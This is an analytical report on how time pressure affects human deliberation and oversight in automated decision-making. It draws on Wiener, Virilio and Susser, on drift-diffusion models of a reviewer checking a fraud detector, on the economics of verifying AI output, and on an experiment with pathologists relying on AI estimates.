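# Time pressure in automated decision-making: effects on deliberation and accountability

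## Philosophical accounts of speed, freedom and judgement

### Control that arrives too late

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that people may understand a machine too late to correct it. Norbert Wiener was the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He was disputing a reassuring belief, common at the time, that a machine's makers can always step in and change its course because nothing comes out of it except what they put in. He granted that people may eventually understand any machine they build, but a machine can finish its task long before anyone works out how it did so, and criticism after that changes nothing. He compared the operator to a driver who reacts to what he sees only after the car has hit the wall.

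To avert a disaster, a person must be able to change the machine's course and must also know when to do it, so slow reflexes are only part of the problem. Wiener illustrated this with locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which the patient's muscles and motor nerves may be sound, but the patient can no longer sense where their limbs are and falls. An operator with a working off switch may likewise not know when to use it, so a stop button alone gives little assurance of control. The operator has to notice, understand and act within the decision window, the interval in which action can still change the outcome. A better switch reduces only the time needed to act. Wiener expected understanding to get harder, because machines that learn develop strategies their programmers did not foresee. He already had an example in checkers (draughts) programs that beat their programmers after ten to twenty hours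 of training.

The problem Wiener describes can also develop over months. In one of his examples, a bottle factory runs at maximum output until its owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock, having learned too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The problem comes from linking two processes that run on different time scales, and Wiener thought it would arise whichever was faster.

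His remedy was to exercise judgement earlier. If a machine acts so fast and irrevocably that nobody can intervene, people had better be quite sure beforehand that the purpose they gave it is the one they want. Judging in advance has its own hazards. Designers cannot train a machine for nuclear war on real nuclear wars, so they would have to use a war game. If the game's scoring differs from what the country actually wants, the machine may choose a strategy that scores well but destroys the country.

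### Less time for political decision

Paul Virilio, a French urbanist and cultural theorist, built a theory of power on a similar mismatch. In *Speed and Politics* (2006, first published in French in 1977), he argues that speed shapes civilisation more than class or wealth does. He called the study of speed dromology, from the Greek word for a race. According to Armitage in *Beyond Postmodernism?*, Virilio wanted a political economy of speed alongside that of wealth and never claimed that the first had replaced the second.

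Virilio's strongest example is nuclear warning time. According to *Speed and Politics*, the superpowers had fifteen minutes' warning of war in 1962, and Soviet rockets in Cuba threatened to cut the American margin to thirty seconds. By 1972 the normal warning was ten minutes for ballistic missiles and two for satellite weapons. The book cites no source for these numbers, but its argument holds even if they are somewhat wrong, because it requires only that below some warning time a head of state can no longer reflect and decide. The state must then let the lowest echelon of its defences launch the interceptors, or leave the decision to a computer. On this reading, the arms treaty that Nixon and Brezhnev signed in 1972 did less to limit the number of weapons than to keep a human being involved in the decision.

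Virilio also saw a problem of legitimacy. He argued that de Gaulle had the French elect their president by universal suffrage partly to make the nuclear threat credible, since it would come from someone the people had chosen. If a program takes the decision, it is unclear what that vote still authorises. Virilio also quoted the engineering writer Andrew Stratton as saying that automation only transfers human error from the stage of action to the stage of conception, which is very similar to the point of Wiener's war game example.

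*Speed and Politics* moves from the missiles to a general law: "the more speed increases, the faster freedom decreases." Virilio gives thin support for this law, citing the controls that railways, airways and motorways require, and the racing driver, who can do little except look out for the next catastrophe. These constraints are real, but a railway timetable that binds the train driver also lets a passenger live in one town and work in another. Kellner, in *Virilio, War, and Technology*, attributes the overreach to Virilio's choice of examples, arguing that a theorist who looks at technology through war will mostly find domination and miss how computers and media can spread power. That objection seems right about the general law, but it does not refute the argument about missiles.

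Judy Wajcman, a sociologist of technology, rejects the idea that technology alone dictates the pace of life. This report relies on the philosopher Daniel Susser's account of her work in *Decision Time* (2022). She asks why people feel short of time although average leisure has grown, and argues that people design the demand for speed into their machines as much as the machines impose it on them. When a reviewer has thirty seconds to check an automated decision, it is therefore worth finding out who set that limit and whether anything outside the office required it.

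The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa treats hurried decisions as one symptom of a hurried society. In Susser's summary, Rosa distinguishes acceleration in technology (transport, communication, production), in social change (how quickly jobs, habits and relationships go out of date) and in the pace of life (how many activities people pack into a day). In his view the three feed one another, as *The Great Bifurcation of Time*, a newsletter essay from Unpredictable Patterns, explains. The Frailest Thing's *Technology, Speed, and Power* (2014) repeats figures attributed to Rosa, which it takes from an essay by Tom Vanderbilt. They put the gain in the speed of human movement since pre-modern times at a hundredfold and the gain in data transmission at around ten billion, while human reactions are no faster than they were in our great-grandfathers' time. Such ratios are a poor guide to any particular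 decision, because a message can arrive instantly and then wait a week for attention.

Rosa's political claim is more useful. He argues that governments face more decisions with less time for each, and so lose the capacity to shape society deliberately and democratically. Machines can speed up an economy, but a democracy still needs time to let people speak. William Scheuerman, a political theorist whom Susser also summarises, argues that this shifts power to the executive. Under liberal constitutions, legislatures are meant to work slowly and think about the future, while executives are meant to act quickly. As events speed up, politics turns to managing the present, which people regard as the executive's strength. Susser's own example of a hurried legislature fits this pattern. Within days of the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Congress passed an authorisation of military force that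 presidents were still using almost two decades later.

Scheuerman and Virilio start from the same premise but disagree about who gains power when decisions must be made quickly. Scheuerman argues that power shifts to the executive. In Virilio's missile case, it shifts further, to a junior officer or a program, because even a president is too slow. Which of them is right about a given decision depends on the time available. A president gains power at the expense of a parliament when there are days to decide, but loses it too when there are only seconds.

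Susser also draws on Elizabeth Cohen, who treats time as something that states distribute. Time is scarce, people need it for nearly everything they want to do, and a right is worth little to a person who has no time to use it. States set the intervals between elections, the time limits for prosecution and the waiting periods before certain medical procedures, and they can give some people's time more weight than others'. On this view, it matters who waits for whom in an automated system, as well as how fast the system runs.

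### Four dimensions of algorithmic speed

These theories concern whole societies, while Susser examines particular decisions. He objects to treating speed as neutral or as good by definition, though he says he does not think it is bad. He distinguishes duration (how long a judgement takes), timing (whether it comes before or after the act it concerns), frequency (how often it recurs) and lived time (how the person judged experiences all this). These overlap, since a judgement that takes no time can also come earlier and more often.

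Susser's main example concerning duration is a post that reads "You bastard! I'm gonna kill you!!" A filter that removes it at once looks justified, but later posts may reveal that the recipient is a friend who had lured the sender to a surprise party. Cleverer software would not necessarily help, because the relevant public information does not yet exist at the moment of decision. Human conduct takes time to unfold, so a judgement can come too early. Susser adds that conversations are open-ended, and a removal during a quarrel may cut it off before it turns into agreement. He also concedes that waiting often fails, since friends leave their shared context unspoken and it may never appear in public. When the threat is real, waiting also leaves the recipient in danger. The example shows that fast removal can do harm, but not that the harm outweighs the benefits.

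Rules can be enforced by preventing violations, as a locked door does, or by punishing them afterwards, as a fine does. Prevention long required someone to decide in advance what to block, but fast software can judge each act as it happens. Banks halt suspicious payments as customers make them, and platforms block images after a user clicks "post" but before anyone sees them. Susser draws on the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain to explain why near-perfect prevention is worrying. Rules are often badly drafted, and perfect enforcement locks in their mistakes. A government's power is also limited to the extent that it cannot enforce every rule. And some rule-breaking suits even its supposed victims, such as a musician who is glad of the free publicity from an unlicensed copy. Susser expects prevention to become the default as decision times approach zero, because designers rarely have a reason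 to add delay. Other pressures, such as the cost of wrongly blocked payments, could work against this shift.

Susser distinguishes between the effects of frequent updating on ankle monitors and on credit scores. An ankle monitor is meant to detect whether someone has crossed a line, so checking location more often makes it more exact. A credit score is supposed to sum up conduct over years. Borrowers could once expect it to change roughly monthly, but credit bureaus now adjust it constantly as new data arrives. Susser argues that the score then starts to work like a row of tripwires, and people have less time to notice that they are going wrong and correct it. This seems true of a score that reacts strongly to each new item. But a bureau could update every minute and still give a single late payment very little weight, so the harm comes from the weighting as much as from the frequency.

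Susser says he can only speculate about lived time. He suggests that judgements are also meant to teach. A borrower should learn from a refusal what prudent borrowing looks like, and a user should learn from the removal of content what the community will not accept. Both need time to absorb the judgement and to dispute it. If decisions come too quickly and too often for people to follow, they may stop regarding those decisions as legitimate.

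### What a change of pace does to an existing practice

Many practices already have a proper tempo, and automation can upset it without anyone deciding that it should. Susser calls this disruption. In his American examples, legislation is supposed to be slow and criminal trials are supposed to be quick. The Constitution gives defendants a right to a speedy trial because the accused may be in jail and the public is paying for the proceedings. That right holds even if the court must therefore do without some relevant evidence.

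The right to a speedy trial shows that deliberation does not always deserve more time. The deadline protects the person judged, for whom delay is itself a loss of liberty. The example also suggests that machines can help by reducing the time spent on work that nobody values for its own sake. Software that searches thousands of documents for the lawyers, for instance, shortens the case without shortening the hearing.

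Speeding up a practice that balances several values can shift the balance between them (re-calibration). Susser takes the example of Indiana's automated welfare enrolment from Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*. Caseworkers had guided applicants through the rules, often slowly, before the state brought in call centres and a digital system from IBM. The contract made response time a key measure of performance, but not the accuracy of eligibility decisions. Eubanks found that the targets gave call-centre workers a reason to close cases prematurely. This was more precisely an effect of measuring speed without measuring mistakes than of speed itself. Had the state measured both, it might have got decisions that were quick and correct. The old arrangement had drawbacks too, since an eligible family that waits weeks for a correct decision goes without the money in the meantime.

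Displacement happens when saving time at one stage of a process adds work at another. Social media companies automated the removal of posts, users demanded a right to contest the errors, and the companies had to build slow appeal procedures. These appeals can cancel the time saved. Suppose a human moderator needs two minutes for a post and a filter needs one second. If one in ten of the filter's decisions leads to an appeal, and each appeal takes half an hour of somebody's time, the automated process takes an average of about three minutes per post, although timing only the first step would show one second.

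The last issue is what Susser calls temporal fairness, the question of who is subject to fast decisions and who is given more time. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* revealed that Facebook ran a separate review, known internally as XCheck, for politicians, celebrities and other prominent users. An ordinary user's post could come down as soon as the system flagged it. A prominent user's flagged post stayed up, at least for a while, and went to better-trained full-time staff. The same pattern has harsher effects in car lending. Lenders install devices that let them disable a car remotely the moment a borrower misses a payment, mainly in the cars of "subprime" borrowers, those with low credit scores. Borrowers with better scores get time to catch up.

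Slowness is a privilege in both of these cases, but in an airport queue it is a burden that people with higher status pay to avoid. Disadvantaged people therefore do not always get the slower service or always the faster one. They tend to get the pace that suits somebody else, so Cohen's point about whose time counts applies literally here.

### Whether speed reduces freedom

Virilio's law fails as a generality, but narrower versions of it may hold, and which ones do depends on what freedom is. Suppose Ana works for a bank, monitoring a fraud detector. It flags a customer's transfer and will cancel it in thirty seconds unless she releases it. This arrangement, in which the machine acts unless someone stops it, is called a veto window. Without the time limit, she would have four options: accept the machine's advice and let the cancellation stand, reject it and release the money, wait until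 the next day to see whether the customer's other payments look normal, or telephone the customer and ask, which takes about four minutes.

In thirty seconds, Ana can accept or reject the cancellation, but she cannot ask about it first, since the answer would come after the transfer had been cancelled. Nor can she put off the decision, because doing nothing for half a minute counts as accepting. If the bank reversed the default, so that the transfer went through unless she stopped it, doing nothing would count as rejecting the cancellation. A veto window does not let her leave the matter open, and whoever designs the default decides how her silence is counted.

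Suppose the screen also has a button that holds the transfer for a day. Pressing it takes a second, but Ana is hurrying and never thinks of it. The deadline did not remove this option, because she could still have taken it. A reminder on the screen would fix this, but to give her back the telephone call, the bank would have to lengthen the window or change what happens when it closes. The two losses also call for different evidence. Anyone with a stopwatch and a description of the process can find the removed options, but finding the unconsidered ones requires studying people. Some cases fall in between, such as a hold that Ana can use only after filling in a one-minute form. For her purposes that option is gone, even if the screen shows it.

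On the simplest account, people's freedom depends on the options that external constraints leave open to them. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Freedom, Agency, and Information Technology*, call this negative freedom and treat it as one part of freedom as a whole. By this measure, speed has reduced Ana's freedom relative to a slow version of the same review, because she has lost two of her four options. But if the alternative is a bank with no fast detector, where the transfer leaves at once and staff hear of the fraud a week later, the machine's speed gave Ana the only two options she has. Both comparisons are fair, so the claim that speed reduces people's freedom means very little without a stated alternative.

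More options are not always better. Rubel and colleagues and the philosopher John Danaher both cite the "paradox of choice", the finding that having a great many options can leave people anxious or unable to decide. With thirty seconds to decide, Ana might do worse with twelve buttons than with two. She needs the right response to be among her options. For the friendly death threat, the right response was to wait, which a reviewer who could only remove or approve it immediately could not have done.

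Danaher (2019), in *The Ethics of Algorithmic Outsourcing in Everyday Life*, adapts the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's test for autonomy, which requires enough rationality to plan, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. Danaher doubts that digital tools do much damage to the first condition, since an assistant that helps people carry out their plans presupposes that they can plan. He was thinking of running apps and film recommendations. A countdown is a harder case because it leaves people's capacity to plan intact but removes the chance to use it, and Raz's formulation requires that people actually use these faculties in choosing. On this view, the forgotten hold button is a loss of autonomy, even though the number of options Ana has is unchanged.

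The origin of a deadline also matters to autonomy. Danaher, who wrote his chapter while software blocked his access to distractions, argues plausibly that a constraint people choose for their own ends can increase their autonomy. A committee that limits itself to ten minutes because its meetings drift has chosen such a constraint. Rubel and colleagues describe the opposite extreme, in which designers deliberately exploit the limits of people's thinking, as a deliberative challenge to freedom. Ana's thirty seconds might exist because the payment network settles then, or they might equally exist because the bank noticed that hurried staff agree with the machine and that agreement saves money. She has the same options either way, but only in the second case is the bank using her haste to undermine her judgement.

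In the same chapter, Rubel and colleagues describe a slower danger. They imagine a person raised in a closed community who could leave at any time but never wants to, because the community has shaped what she is able to want. Similarly, a reviewer who has spent years working under a countdown might stop thinking of telephone calls as part of the job, and might still not make them after the bank gives her an hour. If that happens, extra time alone will not undo the deadline's effect. Philosophers can describe this possibility, but they cannot determine how common it is through philosophy alone.

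The third conception is non-domination, which Rubel and colleagues take from Philip Pettit. It requires that nobody be in a position to interfere with a person at will, even if nobody does. Their example is a woman who may vote only with her husband's permission, and who is unfree even when he gives it. For Ana, this shifts attention from the length of the window to the person who sets it. If her manager can cut it from thirty seconds to five without giving a reason or hearing an objection, he dominates her even if he never does so. A short window need not involve domination if it follows from a published rule that staff can challenge.

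The same applies to the people subject to these decisions. On this view, the lender's device is objectionable because it gives the lender the power to stop a stranger's car at will, and even a lender who always shows mercy has that power. Speed makes this worse because the borrower can argue only after the car has stopped. But power can be just as arbitrary without speed. An official who may delay an application for as long as he likes dominates the applicant, and a machine with a fixed two-day limit might free her from him. Of the three conceptions, this one gives Virilio the least support. It is also the only one that explains how a generous deadline can be a favour that somebody is free to withdraw.

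### Which parts of the argument need measurement

A fair amount of what time pressure does to decisions can be established without experiment. If a telephone call takes four minutes, it cannot be completed in a thirty-second window. If the fact that would settle a case does not yet exist, an instant judgement cannot rest on it, however good the judge. An operator who can stop a machine but cannot tell in time when to stop it does not control it, as Wiener could establish by reasoning alone. It also follows that when a procedure relied on something that takes time, such as a caseworker's questions, a faster version is a different procedure and not just the old one at lower cost.

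These arguments give no estimate of how large the effects are, which is what most practical disputes are about. *Speed and Politics* relies on a threshold below which a leader can no longer deliberate, but it gives warning times without measuring how long deliberation takes. Assessing the case of the threatening post would require knowing how often clarifying context arrives within an hour, how often it reverses the verdict, and what harm real threats do in that hour. Indiana's contract explains why workers had a reason to hurry, but counts of wrongful refusals before and after the contract would be needed to estimate how many applicants the hurry hurt. The drift of power that Scheuerman describes would have to appear across many decisions, and a vote taken days after a terrorist attack is close to the most favourable single case for his argument.

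The least settled question is whether more time would lead people to consider options they now overlook. People who miss the hold button when they have thirty seconds might notice it if they had three minutes. But they might also spend the extra time becoming surer of the machine's first suggestion, or their employer might notice the slack and send them six times as many cases.

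## Models of deciding and checking under a deadline

### Why people buy speed

*There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg, 2018) explains why faster machines are useful. Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, starts with productivity, since a faster process produces more in an hour or does the same work in less time. Speed can also make an action timely. Japan's earthquake warning system stops trains before the shaking reaches them, and an airbag's control unit decides whether to fire within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash. Either would be useless if it were much slower. Gains from timeliness tend to come in steps, though. A route planner that answers within a minute is fast enough for a driver, and a quicker answer is only more convenient.

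Competition is another reason for speed. When the fastest competitor takes most of the winnings, as in some kinds of trading, competitors can gain by running faster than the work warrants and neglecting quality and safety. Speed also improves feedback. Someone who steers a boat with delayed reactions overcorrects, and the boat swings from side to side until the corrections come sooner. If the boat speeds up but the helmsman's reactions don't, steering that used to work can suddenly fail.

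Sandberg uses the term "cybernetic gap" for a difference in speed between a computation and whatever controls it. He also describes an "ethical gap" between the speed of computation and that of human judgement, which arises because people need time to decide what the machine should aim at. A faster controller can sometimes close a cybernetic gap, but not an ethical one. Stock exchanges, for example, use automatic circuit breakers to halt trading, although these respond only to the kinds of problem that someone specified in advance. Drone pilots face both gaps. As the aircraft's systems get faster, the human in the loop (the person whose approval the machine needs before it can act) becomes the slowest part and limits performance. But exercising moral responsibility takes time, and the pilot gets the blame for slowness as well as for bad decisions. Sandberg measures neither gap, so he identifies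 where control may fail but not the speed at which it would.

### Options that drop out of the comparison

Ana, who monitors the bank's fraud detector, doesn't have time to make her telephone call. She could still press the hold button, but she overlooks it. *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1986) offers an account of how a deadline leads people to overlook options they still have.

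One simulation study measured the effort of deciding by counting elementary steps, such as reading a value or comparing two values. A computer applied ten decision rules to thousands of random problems, each with two to eight options and two to eight attributes per option. In some runs a rule could take as many steps as it needed, while in others it had to stop after 150, 100 or 50.

The most thorough rule scores one option on every attribute, weights each score by the attribute's importance, and adds up the results before moving to the next option. With eight options and eight attributes, this takes about 400 steps. A limit of 50 steps leaves time to score roughly one option and none of the other seven. A simpler rule, elimination by aspects, starts with the most important attribute and eliminates every option that falls short on it, then does the same with the next attribute. Someone who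 follows this rule considers every option early on but learns little about each.

Payne and his co-authors scored accuracy on a scale where random choice gets 0 and the thorough rule with unlimited time gets 1. Under the tightest limit, the thorough rule's score fell to 0.2 in one set of problems, while that of elimination by aspects fell only from 0.69 to 0.56. Elimination by aspects was the most accurate of the ten rules in three of the four kinds of problem. When time is very short, it seems better to know a little about every option than a lot about one or two.

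Two small experiments tested whether people adapt in this way. In the first, sixteen students chose among four gambles on a screen that hid each payoff and probability in a box, which opened when they moved the mouse over it. They opened an average of 35 boxes per choice with no time limit and about 17 with a fifteen-second limit. Under the limit they also spent less time on each box, 0.49 seconds instead of 0.67, and gave slightly more of their time to the most likely outcome. They appeared to switch to comparing the gambles one attribute at a time, though one of the main measures narrowly missed statistical significance. In the second experiment, ten other students with a twenty-five-second limit worked faster and showed weaker signs of being selective about information, but they did not change how they compared the gambles.

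Payne and colleagues suggest from this comparison that people facing a deadline first speed up, then drop less important information, and switch to a simpler rule only if that is still not enough. This order is plausible, but the evidence comes from 26 students in two separate groups. The fifteen-second limit reduced accuracy mainly in the first half of the session. By the second half, students did about as well with the limit as without it, which suggests that people can learn to work under a deadline if the problems stay similar.

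These students were shown all four options, but Ana has to think of the telephone call herself, so the experiments may well understate how many options hurried people fail to consider at work. Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn (2026) review research on teams of people and machines in *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making*. They note that stress can make people consider fewer alternatives and stick to their first choice. They add that experts often develop rules of thumb that work well at speed, so the harm depends on who is deciding as well as on how much time they have.

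### How much evidence is enough

Suppose Ana has to decide whether the flagged transfer is fraud, and when to stop reading. According to *Understanding the causes of adapting and failing to adapt to time pressure* (Palada, Neal and colleagues, 2023), people classifying items against a deadline can process information faster, use less of it, or lean towards one of the answers. The drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick two-way choices, has a separate parameter for each of these responses.

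In this model, Ana keeps a running total of the evidence. Each detail she reads (the payee, the amount, the hour) moves the total towards one answer or the other. The total x drifts towards the correct answer at an average rate v, but misleading details also move it at random, so over a short time dt it changes by dx = v dt + dW, where dW is random noise with variance dt. She decides when the total reaches an upper bound, +a, or a lower bound, −a. A high v means the evidence is clear or she reads it quickly, and a high a means she wants a lot of evidence before she decides.

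Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, give formulas for the results. If the total starts at zero and the noise has size 1, then

- accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))
- mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, a function that levels off at 1. With v = 0.5 and a = 3, Ana is right 95% of the time and takes 5.4 time units on average. With a = 1 she is right 73% of the time and takes 0.9 units. A deadline that makes her lower her bound buys time with accuracy.

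Lowering the bound need not mean that Ana is careless. The model is the continuous form of a statistical test that George Barnard and Abraham Wald developed independently in the 1940s. No other procedure reaches the same error rate in less time on average. If Ana has to decide faster and cannot read any faster, lowering the bound is the best she can do.

If Ana sees the machine's advice before she starts reading, and that advice is right 90% of the time, the odds are nine to one that it is correct. The running total is proportional to the logarithm of the odds, and equal to it when v = 0.5, so she should start at ln 9, or about 2.2, on the machine's side instead of at zero.

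If Ana's bound is 1, she has passed it before reading anything, so she accepts the advice immediately. She is right 90% of the time, compared with 73% on her own, but she catches none of the machine's errors. This is overreliance, which means accepting machine advice when it is wrong, and it happens because she has no time to read anything that could outweigh the advice. It does not come from automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other available evidence, because she has given the advice the correct weight.

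With a bound of 3 she does read, and she catches about 55% of the machine's errors. She takes 5.0 units on average when the machine is wrong and 1.6 when it is right, because when it is wrong the evidence has to move her away from her starting point. The table gives the same calculation for other bounds.

| Bound a | Accuracy alone | Time alone | Accuracy with advice | Machine errors caught | Time when machine is wrong | Time when machine is right |
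|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.9 | 90% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 92% | 4.2 | 92% | 26% | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 95% | 5.4 | 95% | 55% | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 98% | 7.7 | 98% | 84% | 9.8 | 3.6 |

Except in the first row, the advice saves Ana time without changing her accuracy. At a bound of 3, her average time drops from 5.4 units to 1.9. She makes about 47 mistakes in a thousand cases either way, but the advice changes where they occur. Working alone, she makes about five of them in the hundred cases where the machine is wrong. With advice, she makes about 45 of them there. The advice therefore does no harm if the bank employs her to improve its decisions overall, but it makes her much worse at catching the machine's errors.

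A fixed cutoff makes this worse. Suppose the bank ends every review after two time units and Ana keeps her bound at 3. The cutoff interrupts about 22% of her reviews when the machine is right and about 65% when it is wrong. If she then goes with whichever answer is ahead, she catches about 19% of the machine's errors instead of 55%. Her overall accuracy falls only from 95% to 91%, so a manager who watched that figure alone could miss the change. If the bank instead treats silence as agreement, as it does in her veto window, she catches fewer than 1% of the errors, because the evidence almost never has time to fall from 2.2 to −3.

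Even without a cutoff, Ana may do better to skip the reading. Bogacz and colleagues prove that one compromise between speed and accuracy is always best for someone who wants the most correct answers per unit of time. Suppose that opening and filing a case takes Ana one unit and that the queue never ends. Accepting everything unread gives her 0.9 correct decisions per unit of time, while reading with a bound of 3 gives her 0.33. With these numbers, reading is better only if a mistake does more than about seven times as much harm as a correct decision does good. A wrongly cancelled rent payment could easily do that much harm, but most of it falls on the customer, and Ana's employer may count only the cases she closes.

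### More cases than anyone can read

Ana's trouble so far has come from a deadline on each transfer. Throughput pressure comes from the number of cases per reviewer and can occur without such deadlines. An eight-hour day has 28,800 seconds, so a reviewer who takes no breaks has 48 seconds for each of 600 cases, or 4.8 seconds for each of 6,000.

The diffusion model gives a rough estimate of how many more errors a reviewer misses with less time per case. If one time unit is 25 seconds, a reviewer with a bound of 3 and machine advice that is right 90% of the time needs 48 seconds per case on average, which is just enough time for 600 cases a day. The machine makes 60 errors in those cases, of which the reviewer catches about 33 and misses 27. At 6,000 cases a day, the machine makes 600 errors. If the reviewer lowers the bound until the average case takes 4.8 seconds, the share of errors caught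 drops from 55% to about 8%, so the reviewer catches about 47 and misses 553. Reviewing a random tenth of the cases at the original bound and accepting the machine's advice on the rest would catch slightly fewer, about 33.

Amdahl's law explains why work piles up at the reviewer's desk. The computer designer Gene Amdahl proposed it in 1967 to describe how much extra processors speed up a job. If a share p of a job becomes s times as fast and the rest does not change, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. Suppose a clerk spends nine minutes preparing a case and one minute checking it, and software then does the preparation a hundred times as fast. The case now takes about 65 seconds instead of 600, which is roughly nine times as fast. No software could make it more than ten times as fast while the check still takes a minute.

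The check has gone from a tenth of the work to 92% of it. Halving it to thirty seconds would make the whole case seventeen times faster than it was originally, a bigger gain than instantaneous preparation could bring. A manager who wants more speed therefore has a strong reason to cut the check, whatever its value. Sandberg similarly observes that in any exchange between fast and slow participants, the slowest one sets the pace, which gives fast systems a reason to deal mainly with each other.

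Amdahl's law applies to steps that must be done in sequence. Separate cases can go to separate people, so ten reviewers could give each of the 6,000 cases its 48 seconds. Hiring more reviewers can therefore relieve throughput pressure. Time pressure on a single case is harder to relieve this way, because nine extra colleagues would not shorten Ana's four-minute telephone call.

### The price of checking

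Several papers from 2026 treat the cost of checking AI output as an economic problem. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) make the broadest claim in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They argue that the cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, but the cost of verifying the result falls slowly because it depends on human time. As the gap widens, machines can cheaply do more work that people cannot afford to check. "Human verification bandwidth" then limits growth more than intelligence does. They think this also explains why chat, images and short pieces of code caught on first, since users can judge them in seconds.

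In their model, a firm gains privately by deploying unverified systems and passes part of the risk on to everyone else. They also expect the supply of checkers to shrink, because people learn to judge work by doing the junior version of it, which firms are automating. This is all theory, and much of it depends on the assumption that human checking stays expensive. Better tools could make it cheaper, which is why the three economists recommend investing in them.

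*Execution and Evaluation* (2026) models the shortage of checking time with a simple formula. Machines can do a fixed share of the checking at any volume, and the rest takes up limited human time. If a reviewer can properly check 600 cases a day and machines handle 20% of the checking, then at 1,200 cases human time covers half of what is left, so the checked share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. At 6,000 cases it is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28, and it never falls below 0.2 at any volume. The formula describes only how much gets checked. Unchecked output may be good, and a low checked share does harm only in proportion to the errors it lets through.

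The reviewer would catch more errors if she could spend the day on the 600 cases the detector is most likely to have got wrong. *NOVA* (2026), a mathematical study of AI systems that search for new knowledge, considers a system that generates many candidates and verifies some of them. When verifying takes far more resources than generating, the pace of discovery depends mostly on how much the system can verify. The paper gives no general rule for dividing effort between the two, because the best split depends on how well the system can rank its candidates before they are checked. Ranking matters at the bank too. If the detector's confidence scores are low where it tends to be wrong, sending Ana the least certain tenth of cases could put most of its errors in front of her. If the scores are uninformative, she might as well draw cases at random.

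Machines could also do more of the checking. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), a study of AI agents that write software, an agent that verified every one of its own steps cost 3.0 to 3.9 times as much to run as one without verification. Using a small separate model reduced this to 2.1 to 2.3 times. Even at four times the cost, a machine may be much cheaper than paying a person to do the same check, so expense alone would not rule this out. A more serious objection, from Catalini and colleagues, is that one AI system may share another's blind spots. In that case, the 20% in the formula would look like checking but would not catch the errors that matter.

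These models all concern how much checking an organisation has the capacity to do. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) instead models how much a single worker will choose to do. A worker who does the task by hand puts in the full effort herself. One who delegates pays for the machine, spends effort on whatever checking she does, and has to redo the task if she finds an error. Finding an error therefore leaves her worse off than missing it, unless her employer makes up the difference. In the model, a small improvement in the machine or a small change in the worker's own ability can make her switch abruptly from checking the machine's work to delegating without checking. In the drift-diffusion model, by contrast, the share of the machine's errors that Ana catches falls gradually to zero as the machine improves. Which model is closer to real behaviour matters to anyone watching for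 problems, because a gradual decline leaves some time to notice it.

### What the models leave out

The diffusion model allows only two answers, with no way to wait or ask, so it cannot represent the telephone call Ana wanted to make. Payne's simulation allows up to eight options, but the problem supplies all of them. None of these models covers a person thinking of something that was not on the screen, which is a large part of deliberation.

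They also assume that the person reads the evidence independently of the advice. But a reviewer who has just seen the word "fraud" may read an ordinary late-night payment as suspicious, in which case the advice affects both her starting point and how she reads the evidence. The cases the machine gets wrong may also be hard for the reviewer. If the evidence is half as clear in those cases (v = 0.25) and Ana keeps the same starting point and bounds, she catches about 35% of the machine's errors instead of 55%.

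The models also leave out fatigue. Case 590 takes the same time as case 1, although Neerincx and colleagues warn that prolonged time pressure can exhaust people. All mistakes have the same weight, so a cancelled coffee order counts as much as a cancelled deposit on a house.

Finally, Ana is assumed to know the machine is right 90% of the time. If she believed it was right 99% of the time, she would start at 4.6 and accept everything unread, even with the strictest bound in the table.

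## Laboratory experiments on machine advice under time pressure

The diffusion model predicts that a reviewer who is short of time will defer to the machine more often, which can be the right choice if the advice is good. Several experiments have found that hurried people move towards the machine's answer, though usually not by much. In some set-ups, a tighter time limit has the opposite effect, and people stick to what they already thought.

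### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists and more than half with over 15 years' experience. Participants looked at images of stained tissue and estimated what percentage of the cells were tumour cells, a number laboratories use to judge whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test. Each person judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, judged the same images again with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

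The researchers measured reliance by how far people had moved towards the AI. If I is a person's unaided estimate, A the AI's estimate and F the final one, then

reliance = |F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|)

A pathologist who estimates 20% alone, sees the AI's estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has a reliance score of 0.5. Ignoring the AI scores 0, and adopting its answer scores 1. Mean reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it (p = 0.017).

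This extra reliance did no visible harm on average. The AI reduced the pathologists' mean error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Time pressure raised their mean error by 1.7 points when they worked alone and by 0.5 points when they had the AI's help, but the difference between these increases was well short of statistical significance.

Rosbach and colleagues also looked for cases in which someone abandoned a correct answer after seeing the AI's estimate. They counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or about 7%, a person who had been right alone ended up wrong after seeing a wrong AI estimate. In 29 others, a person who had been wrong alone ended up right after seeing a correct one. The harmful switches were no more common under the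 countdown, with 19 in each condition. But the resulting estimates were further from the truth under the countdown, off by an average of 27.8 points compared with 19.4, and the researchers conclude that time pressure makes this kind of error more severe. With only 19 cases in each condition and such widely varying errors, the difference could easily be due to chance.

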